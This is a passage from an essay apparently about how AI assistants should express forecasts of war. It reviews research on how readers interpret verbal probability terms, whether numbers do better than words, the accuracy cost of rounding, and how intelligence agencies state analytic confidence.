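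Giving a number may not solve this problem. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, recount an experiment about the risk of catching malaria on a trip. People who thought the trip was to Honolulu described the risk in weaker terms, such as "quite unlikely", than people who thought it was to Calcutta. The Calcutta group also later recalled a higher numerical probability. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, found that how typical an event seems can have this effect regardless of how often people believe it happens. By that logic, a 20% chance of an attack might feel larger if the preparations look like the start of a famous war.

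The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret these words. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what number their doctor had in mind when warning of, say, a "slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer. People tended to assume a higher number when the condition seemed more serious. But cancer is also rarer than warts, and rarity lowers the number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of severity. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, ran three studies that varied severity while avoiding differences in how common the outcome was, and people still inferred higher probabilities for worse outcomes.

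These studies used environmental examples, so applying them to war is again an extrapolation. If the findings carry over, "some chance" of a nuclear strike would sound more probable than "some chance" of a border skirmish. But nuclear strikes are also far rarer than skirmishes, and these studies don't show whether severity or rarity would have the larger effect.

In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers of intelligence statements disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". The two words also aren't quite symmetric around 50%. Wark's analysts most often gave 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same pattern in general use, with positive words closer to 50% than their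 negatives.

An analyst following ICD 203 can write "unlikely" for a 35% chance, which was Polymarket's price for a US strike on Iran by the end of June. But when Wintle's participants read "unlikely" without a sentence around it, they put it at 22% on average.

"A small chance" and "unlikely" can also suggest different actions. Wark's respondents put "some slight chance" at 10% and "unlikely" at 20%. Yet "there is a slight chance they will shell the city" sounds more like a reason to leave than "they are unlikely to shell the city", because it draws attention to the shelling rather than to its absence. In a medical experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019),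 in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, concluded that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. An assistant may therefore give advice about whether to evacuate without meaning to, although this extrapolates from treatments to evacuation.

A different problem could arise when a forecast has a range of outcomes, such as how long a war will last. Suppose an assistant says the war is "unlikely" to last eighteen months and means a 20% chance. A reader might think that eighteen months is the longest the war could last, or that it could not last that long. This is a guess rather than a finding, but the assistant can easily avoid the problem by saying "about one chance in five that it lasts eighteen months or longer".

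Readers' own views may also affect how they interpret the words. Heuer imagines an ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the embassy in Cairo. If he already thinks the odds are one in a hundred, he may do very little. If he thinks they are one in four, he may do quite a bit. The report is consistent with both. The evidence is mixed. Studies of IPCC statements have found that beliefs about climate change are related to how people interpret the words. Wintle and colleagues found no link between how conservative readers were and their best estimates for intelligence statements. But they didn't ask about readers' views on foreign policy, which would have been a fairer test, because someone who supports one side in a war has a stronger reason to read "likely" as "certain" than someone who merely votes conservative.

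Vagueness about an event can also affect the probability readers assign to it. Budescu and colleagues noticed that people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot nights and cold days than in one about a sea-level rise of four meters. The sentences differed in other ways, so vagueness may not be the cause. But when an assistant says that "escalation" is likely, a reader can count less serious events as escalation as well as assign a higher probability, and it is hard to tell afterwards which the reader did.

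Assistants also answer in dozens of languages. *Lost in translation?*, which compared British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more from reader to reader. Budescu reports that in the 17-language survey, printing the numerical range beside the word made interpretations more similar across languages. This is a strong argument for printing the range when an assistant gives the same forecast to people in Taipei and London.

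### Scales based on readers' own usage

If readers won't look up a word's official meaning, a scale could adopt the meaning they already give it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this twice in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). In the first attempt, they used American readers' interpretations of the IPCC's four main terms to set each boundary where one word stopped being the best fit and the next began. They then checked the new bands against British and Australian readers' estimates for IPCC sentences. Roughly 40% to 50% of those estimates fell inside the new bands, compared with about 26% inside the IPCC's, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's key and had never seen the new one.

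The new bands, however, have no word for the middle of the scale, so "likely" starts at 40% or 45%, depending on the method. An assistant that adopted them could call a war "likely" even if it put the probability below 50%.

In the second study, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could substitute for each of eight phrases. Averaging the ratings gives a curve for each phrase, called a *membership function*, and a phrase's band is the range where its curve is higher than every other phrase's. The researchers tested these bands on 27 British analysts who had done a similar task. Their interpretations fell inside the Canadian bands 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the one that Britain's Defence Intelligence used then. A simpler method, based only on the value that each analyst thought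 fitted a phrase best, reached 58%.

The 79% figure is impressive, but it makes the method look better than it is. ICD 203 defines "remote" as 1–5% and "almost certain" as 95–99%, and neither range contains a multiple of ten. If the British analysts, like the Canadians, could choose only from the eleven multiples of ten from 0% to 100%, none of them could have agreed with the directive on those words. When Ho and colleagues dropped the two most extreme terms, the ICD 203 scale did about as well as theirs. The samples were also small.

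Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 809 members of the public and got bands fairly close to ICD 203's, with a wider middle and less extreme ends. An assistant that writes in English therefore seems to have little to gain from a new scale. Printing the existing ranges beside the words raised the share of best estimates that fell inside the band from 59% to 82%, and redrawing the boundaries probably wouldn't help as much.

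The ends of the scale are the exception, and redrawing the scale can't fix them. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart that used phrases, mostly from the British yardstick, to describe people's links to an insurgent group. "Remote chance", the lowest term on the yardstick, is supposed to mean 5% at most, but the median answer was 30%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. Participants put "highly unlikely", which is higher on the yardstick, at 10%. They put "realistic possibility" at 60%, although the yardstick keeps it below 50%.

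English was a second language for these readers, and they had no key to the terms. But Ho's British analysts gave "remote chance" an average of 17%, which suggests that at least some native speakers misjudge it too. A scale that followed usage would have to widen its lowest band to include these higher estimates, leaving no word for a 2% chance. Many questions about war involve chances that low, because most countries that people worry about will not be attacked in the next month. The difference between 1% and 10% can determine whether a family leaves a city, and "remote" will not reliably convey that difference without a number beside it.

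## Are numbers better than words, and how many digits are justified?

Readers are more likely to interpret a word like "remote" as intended if a number accompanies it, but the number alone may work just as well. *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (2021), by David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, compared stating a probability as a word, a number, or both. It measured how closely the interpretations of 1,202 people matched a scale that ties words to numerical ranges. The two formats with a number beat the word alone on all three measures, and they also helped people tell low probabilities from high ones. Adding the word to the number brought no further advantage.

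An assistant that writes "a 65% chance" therefore loses no accuracy by leaving out "likely". Leaving the word out may even help, because words also suggest what to do. But the psychologist Teigen points out that choosing between words and numbers has implications too, whether or not the writer intends them. A reader who sees "65%" may assume that somebody calculated it.

Numbers also seem to work better than words when people pass a message on. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) used messages from official documents on politics, the environment, public health and the economy, and found that numbers were more likely than words to convey the message accurately and without bias. The work was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than Mandel and Irwin's experiment. It is relevant to forecasts of war because people often hear them from a relative who asked an AI assistant.

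### Why writers still prefer words

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, virtually all intelligence organizations chose to state probabilities in a standard set of words, the psychologists Dhami and Mandel write in *Words or numbers?* (2021). In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), they note that other people who communicate uncertainty make the same choice, even in climate science. But readers tend to want numbers. People prefer to give probabilities in words and receive them in numbers, according to a summary of the academic review *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*. Most of the Pentagon readers who answered the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 survey liked the agency's percentages, and Marchio found that one group of Pentagon officials singled them out for praise in 1978.

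Some reasons for preferring words are innocent. Dhami and colleagues mention that people learn language early and find words easier and more natural, and that many analysts regard their work as an art. But vagueness can also help a writer persuade. In Thaler, Toma and Wang's *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (2024), participants told other people the probabilities of abstract events, and academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. Senders with an incentive to persuade used language strategically to do so. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of an attack at 55% and wants to alarm readers could call it "probable", which ICD 203 allows, and let them imagine 75%.

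A writer who has a number may also use words instead out of habit, and regret it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected people to understand this as "not too good". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable, and Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

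Numbers have a mixed effect on a forecaster's credibility. Collins and Mandel found that numbers made forecasters more credible, as earlier research had suggested, but only when the forecaster had given an event a low probability and turned out to be wrong. When a low-probability forecast turned out to be right, forecasters who used words were more credible, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. So if an assistant gives a war a 20% chance and the war breaks out, users may find it more credible than if it had written "unlikely".

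### Do numbers look more rigorous than they are?

The usual objection to percentages is that readers will trust them too much. The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency once put percentages on its major judgments, but in 2015 it told analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood.

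*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tests predictions drawn from this objection. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, people who receive them should be more willing to act, or should react more strongly to both good and bad odds. They should also be less willing to wait for more information. The participants were 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers around the rank of colonel, and 1,458 members of the public.

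In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers, and special forces had planned a rescue. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound and that, if they were there, a raid was "very likely" to bring them out alive. They also read that there was an "even chance" that US soldiers would be killed or wounded and that civilian casualties were "unlikely". Other participants read the same text with 65%, 80%, 50% and 35% in place of the words. Everyone then rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

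The numbers made people more cautious, if they had any effect, and didn't increase support for acting even when the odds were good. The 1,458 members of the public read three scenarios: the hostage rescue quoted above, a drone strike, and aid to foreign security forces. Their support for acting fell by 0.45 points on average. Among 208 officials who read the same three scenarios, it fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The other 199 officials read only the hostage scenario. Their support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

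A weakness of the experiment, however, is that its numbers did not match how people usually read the words. The researchers replaced each word with the middle of its band on a scale of seven equal steps, so "unlikely" became 35%, although readers typically take it to mean about 20%. The people who saw numbers therefore saw a much higher risk of civilian casualties than the words usually convey, and that alone could have made them more cautious.

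Another possible explanation is more favorable to numbers. The raid would succeed only if the hostages were there and the soldiers could get them out, and 65% of 80% is 52%. "Likely" and "very likely" sound like good odds, but they can't be multiplied. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which analysts who had to combine verbal probabilities resorted to guesswork. Forecasts about war often combine probabilities in this way. If talks have a 70% chance of failing, and failure would lead to a strike 60% of the time, the chance of a strike by that route is 42%. A reader told that both steps are "likely" may well conclude that the strike is too.

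The evidence therefore counts against the fear that percentages make officials reckless, at least when they come with a warning. Both versions of the briefing told participants that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Nobody tested a figure like "65%" on its own, which is what remains when someone passes on an assistant's answer without its caveats. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that more caution does not always mean a better decision, since acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right choice.

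The objection is stronger for the person producing the number. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public for the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Some answered in percentages, and the rest chose one of seven phrases. The researchers sorted all the answers into the same seven categories before scoring them, so extra digits could not affect the scores. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap among the public was 11%. Other ways of converting the phrases to numbers narrowed the officials' gap to between 6% and 11%.

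The cause was overconfidence. Officials who answered in percentages gave answers that averaged 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who chose phrases. The phrases may have helped by accident. "Remote" covered 0 to 14% on this scale, but people may have avoided it because it sounded more extreme. Only five of the 35 scored questions were about the future, and among the better half of the participants the two formats did about equally well. The result is a reason to check forecasters for overconfidence when they use numbers, which is at least possible with numbers, rather than to hide the overconfidence behind words.

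### How accurate are professional analysts?

Digits are worth keeping only if the forecasts are informative. The best evidence that intelligence forecasts are informative comes from a Canadian government unit whose analysts recorded a probability for most of their forecasts on the Middle East and Africa. They chose from nine values on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and the numbers appeared only in internal drafts. In one forecast, they judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries (names removed) would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

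Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, written by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, which the researchers broke down as follows:

0.240 (uncertainty of the events) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration) = 0.074

The first figure is what the analysts would have scored by always giving the base rate. Discrimination, which measures how well they separated events that happened from those that didn't, reduced that score by about three-quarters. Miscalibration added a little back, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Their forecasts were about eight percentage points closer to 50% than they should have been, and they were even more cautious on difficult and important questions.

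These results look much better than those of the political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier research, who were overconfident. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned in *Judging political judgment* that the two might not be comparable, because the Canadian analysts chose what to forecast, while experts in an academic study have to answer the questions they get. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined a larger set of forecasts and found no evidence that easy topics explained the results. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

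Leaving out some forecasts also made the analysts look slightly more accurate. Mandel and Barnes could not score about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because the analysts had described the event too loosely to say whether it had happened. About 16% of all the unit's unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes put these cases back with middling values, the Brier score rose to 0.090 for the first group and 0.097 for the second, which is still good.

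### What rounding costs

Suppose the true probability of an attack is p and a forecaster reports r. With probability p the attack happens and the forecast scores (1 − r)². Otherwise it scores r². The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

Nobody can avoid the first term, p(1 − p), because even a perfect forecaster doesn't know whether the attack will happen. The second term, (p − r)², is the error added by reporting r instead of p.

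An analyst following ICD 203 may call an attack with an 80% chance "likely". A reader who knows that "likely" covers 55–80% and assumes the middle of the band will think the chance is 67.5%. This error adds a penalty of (0.80 − 0.675)², or about 0.0156, to the expected Brier score, raising it from 0.16 to about 0.176. That is the largest penalty possible for "likely" under this assumption, because 80% is at the edge of the band. If the true probability is uniformly distributed across the band, the average penalty is one-twelfth of the square of the band's width.

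| How the forecaster reports the probability | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| middle of "likely" (55–80%) | 0.0052 | 0.0156 |
| nearest 10% | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| nearest 5% | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| nearest 1% | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |

Replacing "likely" with a probability rounded to the nearest 10% removes most of the penalty for imprecision. Rounding to the nearest 1% instead of the nearest 5% barely improves this score, even for a forecaster who knows the true probability.

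These figures assume that every reader knows the middle of the band, and most readers don't. When readers differ, the loss also includes the variance of their interpretations. Even if Wintle and colleagues' readers had been right on average, the spread of their estimates alone would produce a loss of about 0.017 for "likely" and 0.044 for "unlikely", well above the average loss from rounding. Some of the spread probably came from differences between the statements they read. Still, printing any number seems to matter much more than printing a second digit.

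Real forecasters don't know the true probability, so their digits might be noise. To test this, Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for a US government forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and measured how much worse the Brier score became.

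| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven ICD 203 bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% in each year of the tournament. Three bands correspond to saying only "low", "moderate" or "high", and two bands correspond to phrases such as "we assess that", which mean only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not.

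Using only two or three bands causes large losses for everyone, so an assistant that says only "probably" or "probably not" discards useful information. ICD 203's seven bands cause a small loss for most forecasters, partly because the outermost bands are narrow. With seven equal bands instead, the superforecasters' loss rose from 6.1% to 40.4%.

The superforecasters' percentages make the effect of rounding look larger than it is. The researchers averaged the proportional change on each question, and a small change in a forecast can multiply a tiny score. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounded to 3%, it scores 0.0009, which is nine times as high but still close to zero. On the median question, rounding to the ICD 203 bands worsened superforecasters' scores by 1.7%.

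The study also gives a rough idea of how many levels of probability forecasters can distinguish. For each person, the researchers looked for the smallest number of equal bands that did not make the forecasts significantly worse. Superforecasters needed about 11 bands on average, each about nine percentage points wide. This estimate is cautious, because the method detects finer distinctions in people who have answered more questions. But it doesn't support treating 63% and 65% as different forecasts, even from the best human forecasters. About an hour of training increased the number of bands, as did working in a team. Education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

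The volunteers were not a random sample of analysts. They gave all their forecasts as percentages, so the study shows how rounding affects numerical forecasts, not what would have happened if they had used words from the start. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not apply to wars that are years away. Although the forecasters were volunteers, *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project's combined forecasts were more accurate than those of professional analysts with access to classified information.

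### When 1% and 5% are far apart

The Brier score is a poor guide to small probabilities. If an attack has a 5% chance and an assistant reports 1%, the error adds (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016, to the expected penalty. Reporting 54% for an event with a 50% chance adds the same amount.

Confusing 1% with 5% can affect a decision much more than confusing 50% with 54%. A family that would have to spend $2,000 to leave a city for a month, and would pay $100,000 to avoid being there during an attack, should leave if the chance of an attack is above 2%. At 1%, staying has an expected cost of $1,000, so the family should stay. At 5%, the expected cost of staying is $5,000, so it should leave. The family would leave whether the chance was 50% or 54%.

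Another scoring rule, the logarithmic score, reflects this better. It penalizes a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the penalty is large when a war breaks out that the forecaster had called nearly impossible. The expected penalty for reporting 1% when the true probability is 5% is about 13 times the penalty for reporting 54% when it is 50%.

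The digits that matter most for such decisions are also the hardest to get right. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts in the tournament were exactly 0% or 100%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast below about 14% to the middle of that range, about 7%, and did the same at the top of the scale, the logarithmic score for forecasters as a whole improved. Many of them would have done better to say 7% than 0% or 1%. The superforecasters' scores got worse, so they had some ability to distinguish between probabilities within those ranges.

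The Canadian forecasts show that a correction can improve accuracy on average and still be dangerous for questions about war. Because the analysts were too cautious, Mandel and Barnes made a table for adjusting their probabilities to be more extreme. The adjustment cut the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from about 13 percentage points to under 5, but it also turned every 10% into 0%, including the one about an offensive war. They advise other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying it. Even very good calibration on ordinary political events would not justify an assistant rounding a small chance down to zero when it answers questions about war.

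### A test for digits

Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Anyone with a record of past forecasts can answer this by rounding the forecasts and scoring them again. If the rounded forecasts score worse, the extra digits are justified.

A forecaster can apply the test by computing the average score of a set of resolved forecasts, then rescoring the set with every forecast rounded to the nearest 5%, to the nearest 10%, and to the middle of its ICD 203 band. The coarsest rounding that leaves the score about the same shows how precise the forecasts should be. Forecasts on the same question rise and fall together, so the comparison should treat each question as one observation, as Friedman and colleagues did. It should also include the logarithmic score and examine small probabilities separately,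 because rounding away the difference between 1% and 5% barely changes the Brier score.

When there are few forecasts, rounding them can improve or worsen the score by luck. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a post on a forecasting forum, describes an alternative method that disturbs the forecasts by larger and larger amounts until the score becomes significantly worse. It measures the disturbance in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, the step from 1% to 5% is about ten times as large as the step from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points.

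Detecting the accuracy lost to rounding takes more data than most forecasters have. If a forecaster's probability p is exactly right and is rounded to r, the average loss on the Brier score from rounding reaches twice its standard error after about 16p(1 − p)/(p − r)² independent questions. That is about 160 questions when 80% is rounded to 67.5%, and about 9,300 when 63% is rounded to 65%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence agencies don't track how accurate their forecasts are, so few could test how many digits those forecasts justify. An assistant's developer is in a better position, because it can put thousands of questions with known closing dates to a model and keep every answer. Until it has run that test, multiples of 5% are a sensible default through the middle of the scale, where rounding adds at most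 about 0.0006 to the expected squared error. Below 5%, the nearest multiple may be zero, so the assistant can write "about 1%" or "about 3%" if it has grounds for the difference, and "under 5%" if it doesn't.

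## What does a statement of confidence add to a likelihood?

A forecast of 30% can rest on a hundred comparable cases or on a hunch, and the number looks the same either way. Analysts add a confidence level (low, moderate or high) to describe how sound the forecast's basis is. Readers often mistake this level for another statement of how likely the event is.

In June 2025, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment, which leaked, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by only a few months. A senior official at the agency called it a "preliminary, low confidence assessment" and said that nobody had yet been able to inspect the sites, according to Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025). Fortune reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the same label while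 defending President Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated the program. Experts told Fox News that initial assessments commonly carry the label and that it means the data are limited. Limited data make an estimate more likely to change, but the label alone gave no reason to think that the delay was longer than the agency had estimated rather than shorter.

### Why "likely, with low confidence" makes sense

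Two analysts can give the same probability with very different confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser show this in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* with an example in which both analysts give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election. One has studied the race closely and found it even, while the other knows nothing about it and has no reason to favor either side. Different probabilities can also deserve equal confidence, as when a card drawn from a shuffled deck has a one-in-two chance of being black and a one-in-thirteen chance of being an ace.

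Not everyone accepts that the two scales are separate. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate expressed "low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable fissile material. Arms Control Wonk (2008) asked how evidence that deserves little confidence could make anything probable, and complained that such wording lets officials disregard the estimate.

One answer is that a probability can come from how often something happens in general, as well as from evidence about the case. A doctor can tell a patient, before running any tests, that she very probably doesn't have a rare disease, because hardly anyone has it. Likewise, an analyst who knows nothing about two neighboring countries except that neighbors seldom fight can call an attack very unlikely, with low confidence.

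Some combinations of likelihood and confidence can seem contradictory, though. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, compares two judgments about whether the invented country of Sylvania will invade Freedonia tomorrow. It describes "probably", with moderate confidence, as plausible, and "almost certainly", with low confidence, as "nonsensical". Yet Michael Hayden recalls giving President George W. Bush a judgment much like the second in 2007, when Hayden was director of the CIA. He had no doubt that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons program, but he offered that judgment with only low confidence because he could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon. Bush decided not to strike, partly because his policy required an imminent threat.

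Hayden's certainty seems to have come from background knowledge about why Syria would build such a reactor. Background knowledge can't make an invasion tomorrow almost certain, because invasions are so rare on any given day. Only strong evidence about the particular case could do that, and an analyst who has it should have more than low confidence. So an assistant can reasonably attach low confidence to a small chance of war, but if it calls a war almost certain with low confidence, one of the two labels is probably wrong.

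### What agencies have meant by the word

Kent's 1964 essay doesn't discuss confidence. In the 1950s, according to the university's paper, analysts used the word for margins of error around quantities such as Soviet economic output. In 1984, the Weapons and Space Systems Intelligence Committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability, as ICD 203's scale does now.

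The October 2002 estimate on Iraq judged with "high confidence" that the country was continuing its weapons programs, but didn't define the term. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that it could have meant a 90% chance that the judgment was true, or a chance of about 60% with most analysts agreeing that it was likely to be correct. The case for war looks quite different depending on which was meant, but the question got little discussion at the time.

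The first ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the term, so agencies wrote their own criteria. They all gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the assumptions behind the judgment, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. Suppose several good sources report that an army has orders to attack, but its government often stages false preparations. An agency that looks mainly at its sources could report high confidence, while one that also weighs deception could report low confidence, even if both agree on the evidence and the likelihood.

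Senior officials complained that the statements were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately, which became the rule in the 2015 directive. But he defined confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, reflecting mainly trust in the sources, and readers can easily take "conviction" to mean likelihood. ODNI now lets analysts base confidence on their logic, their sources and their understanding of the topic, but doesn't say how to combine these into a confidence level. Agencies were still revising their guidance in December 2018, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. The university's researchers asked readers whether to reinforce, refine or replace confidence levels, or leave them alone.

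### Evidence, disagreement and the next piece of news

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single level with three separate judgments:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far the estimate depends on evidence about the case rather than on the analyst's starting assumptions.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely the probabilities that informed people could defend differ.
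- *Responsiveness to new information* is how far the estimate could move if analysts kept studying the question for as long as the decision allows.

The reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion, and how much further study would change an estimate can vary separately. Climate scientists run rigorous simulations, but their models still produce different results, so opinion varies widely even though the evidence is reliable. Estimates of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 are highly speculative and open to disagreement, yet another month of study would probably barely change them.

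A small calculation shows how two forecasts of 30% can differ. Suppose someone wants to know how often a certain kind of military build-up ends in an attack. A *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), describes uncertainty about this rate. Roughly, a counts the build-ups that ended in an attack and b counts those that didn't. The probability of an attack in the next case is the mean, a/(a + b). Each new build-up adds 1 to a if it ends in an attack and 1 to b if it doesn't.

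| | Beta(3, 7) | Beta(30, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack now | 3/10 = 30% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 14 points | 5 points |
| After three more cases, all attacks | 6/13 = 46% | 33/103 = 32% |
| After three more cases, no attacks | 3/13 = 23% | 30/103 = 29% |

The two forecasts are equivalent for a decision that can't wait. A company that would evacuate its staff at 40% should keep them in place under either forecast. But three more attacks would push only the Beta(3, 7) forecast past 40%, so a company relying on that forecast has more reason to watch for new cases.

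In this model, the shorter record means weaker evidence, a wider range and an estimate that changes more with new cases. In practice, if no comparable build-up occurs before the deadline, even the forecast based on ten cases may not change. A hundred badly chosen build-ups would also make 30% look much more reliable than it is.

### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team pursuing him put the chance as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) say in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that he concluded the odds were about 50/50. In an interview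 a week after the raid, quoted by WUSF (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation".

John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama judged the odds to be 50/50. It quotes Obama's later remark that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. On this view, the important fact was that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

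Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president could have combined the figures. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one. By the same logic, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the chance that bin Laden is there is their average, about 69%. More credible estimates should get more weight. The lowest came from a "red team" told to challenge the evidence, so it deserved less. Lowering the average out of caution would confuse the chance of finding bin Laden with the cost of a failed raid.

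The argument works only if the advisers have the same information. Morell said they did, and that their differences came from past experience. Friedman and Zeckhauser show what could go wrong otherwise with an example about war. Two analysts start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor by the end of the year. One learns that it has been secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should probably be above 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether an attack is coming, the combined odds are

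(30/70) × (40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 5.4 to 1, or about 84%.

An assistant that averages forecasts from the web could therefore go badly wrong if the forecasters know different things.

Averaging was a sound way to estimate the likelihood, but an average also leaves out why people disagree, which Obama needed to hear. When he asked about the gap, Morell explained that the mistake over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes. In their later article, Friedman and Zeckhauser credit this exchange with helping to frame the president's decision.

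The decision also depended on whether waiting would help. By spring 2011, officials had run out of practical ways to learn more about the compound, and its occupants were becoming more likely to notice the surveillance. At al-Kibar, by contrast, the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush could wait for more information.

Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest giving one probability and describing how it might change within a set period. In one of their examples, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%. Within a month, they see a 35% chance of confirming that he is there, a 15% chance of confirming that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing that changes the estimate. The possible future estimates average out to today's:

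0.35 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.50 × 70% = 70%

Anyone who expects their estimate to be higher, on average, next month should already have raised today's. For example, an assistant that puts the chance of war by June at 30% shouldn't add that it expects to put that chance at 50% next week.

### How readers use confidence statements

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their three-part account on 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. The participants read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue when the chance that the hostages were at the site was 60% or 75%. They also learned whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change the estimate. Each of these details affected at least two of the participants' four ratings, such as whether to approve the operation.

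Participants seemed to combine the details sensibly. When further investigation could change the estimate, their support for gathering more information was 5.3 out of 7 if the analysts disagreed and 5.2 if they didn't. When it couldn't, support was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they didn't. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated the three aspects of their confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time.

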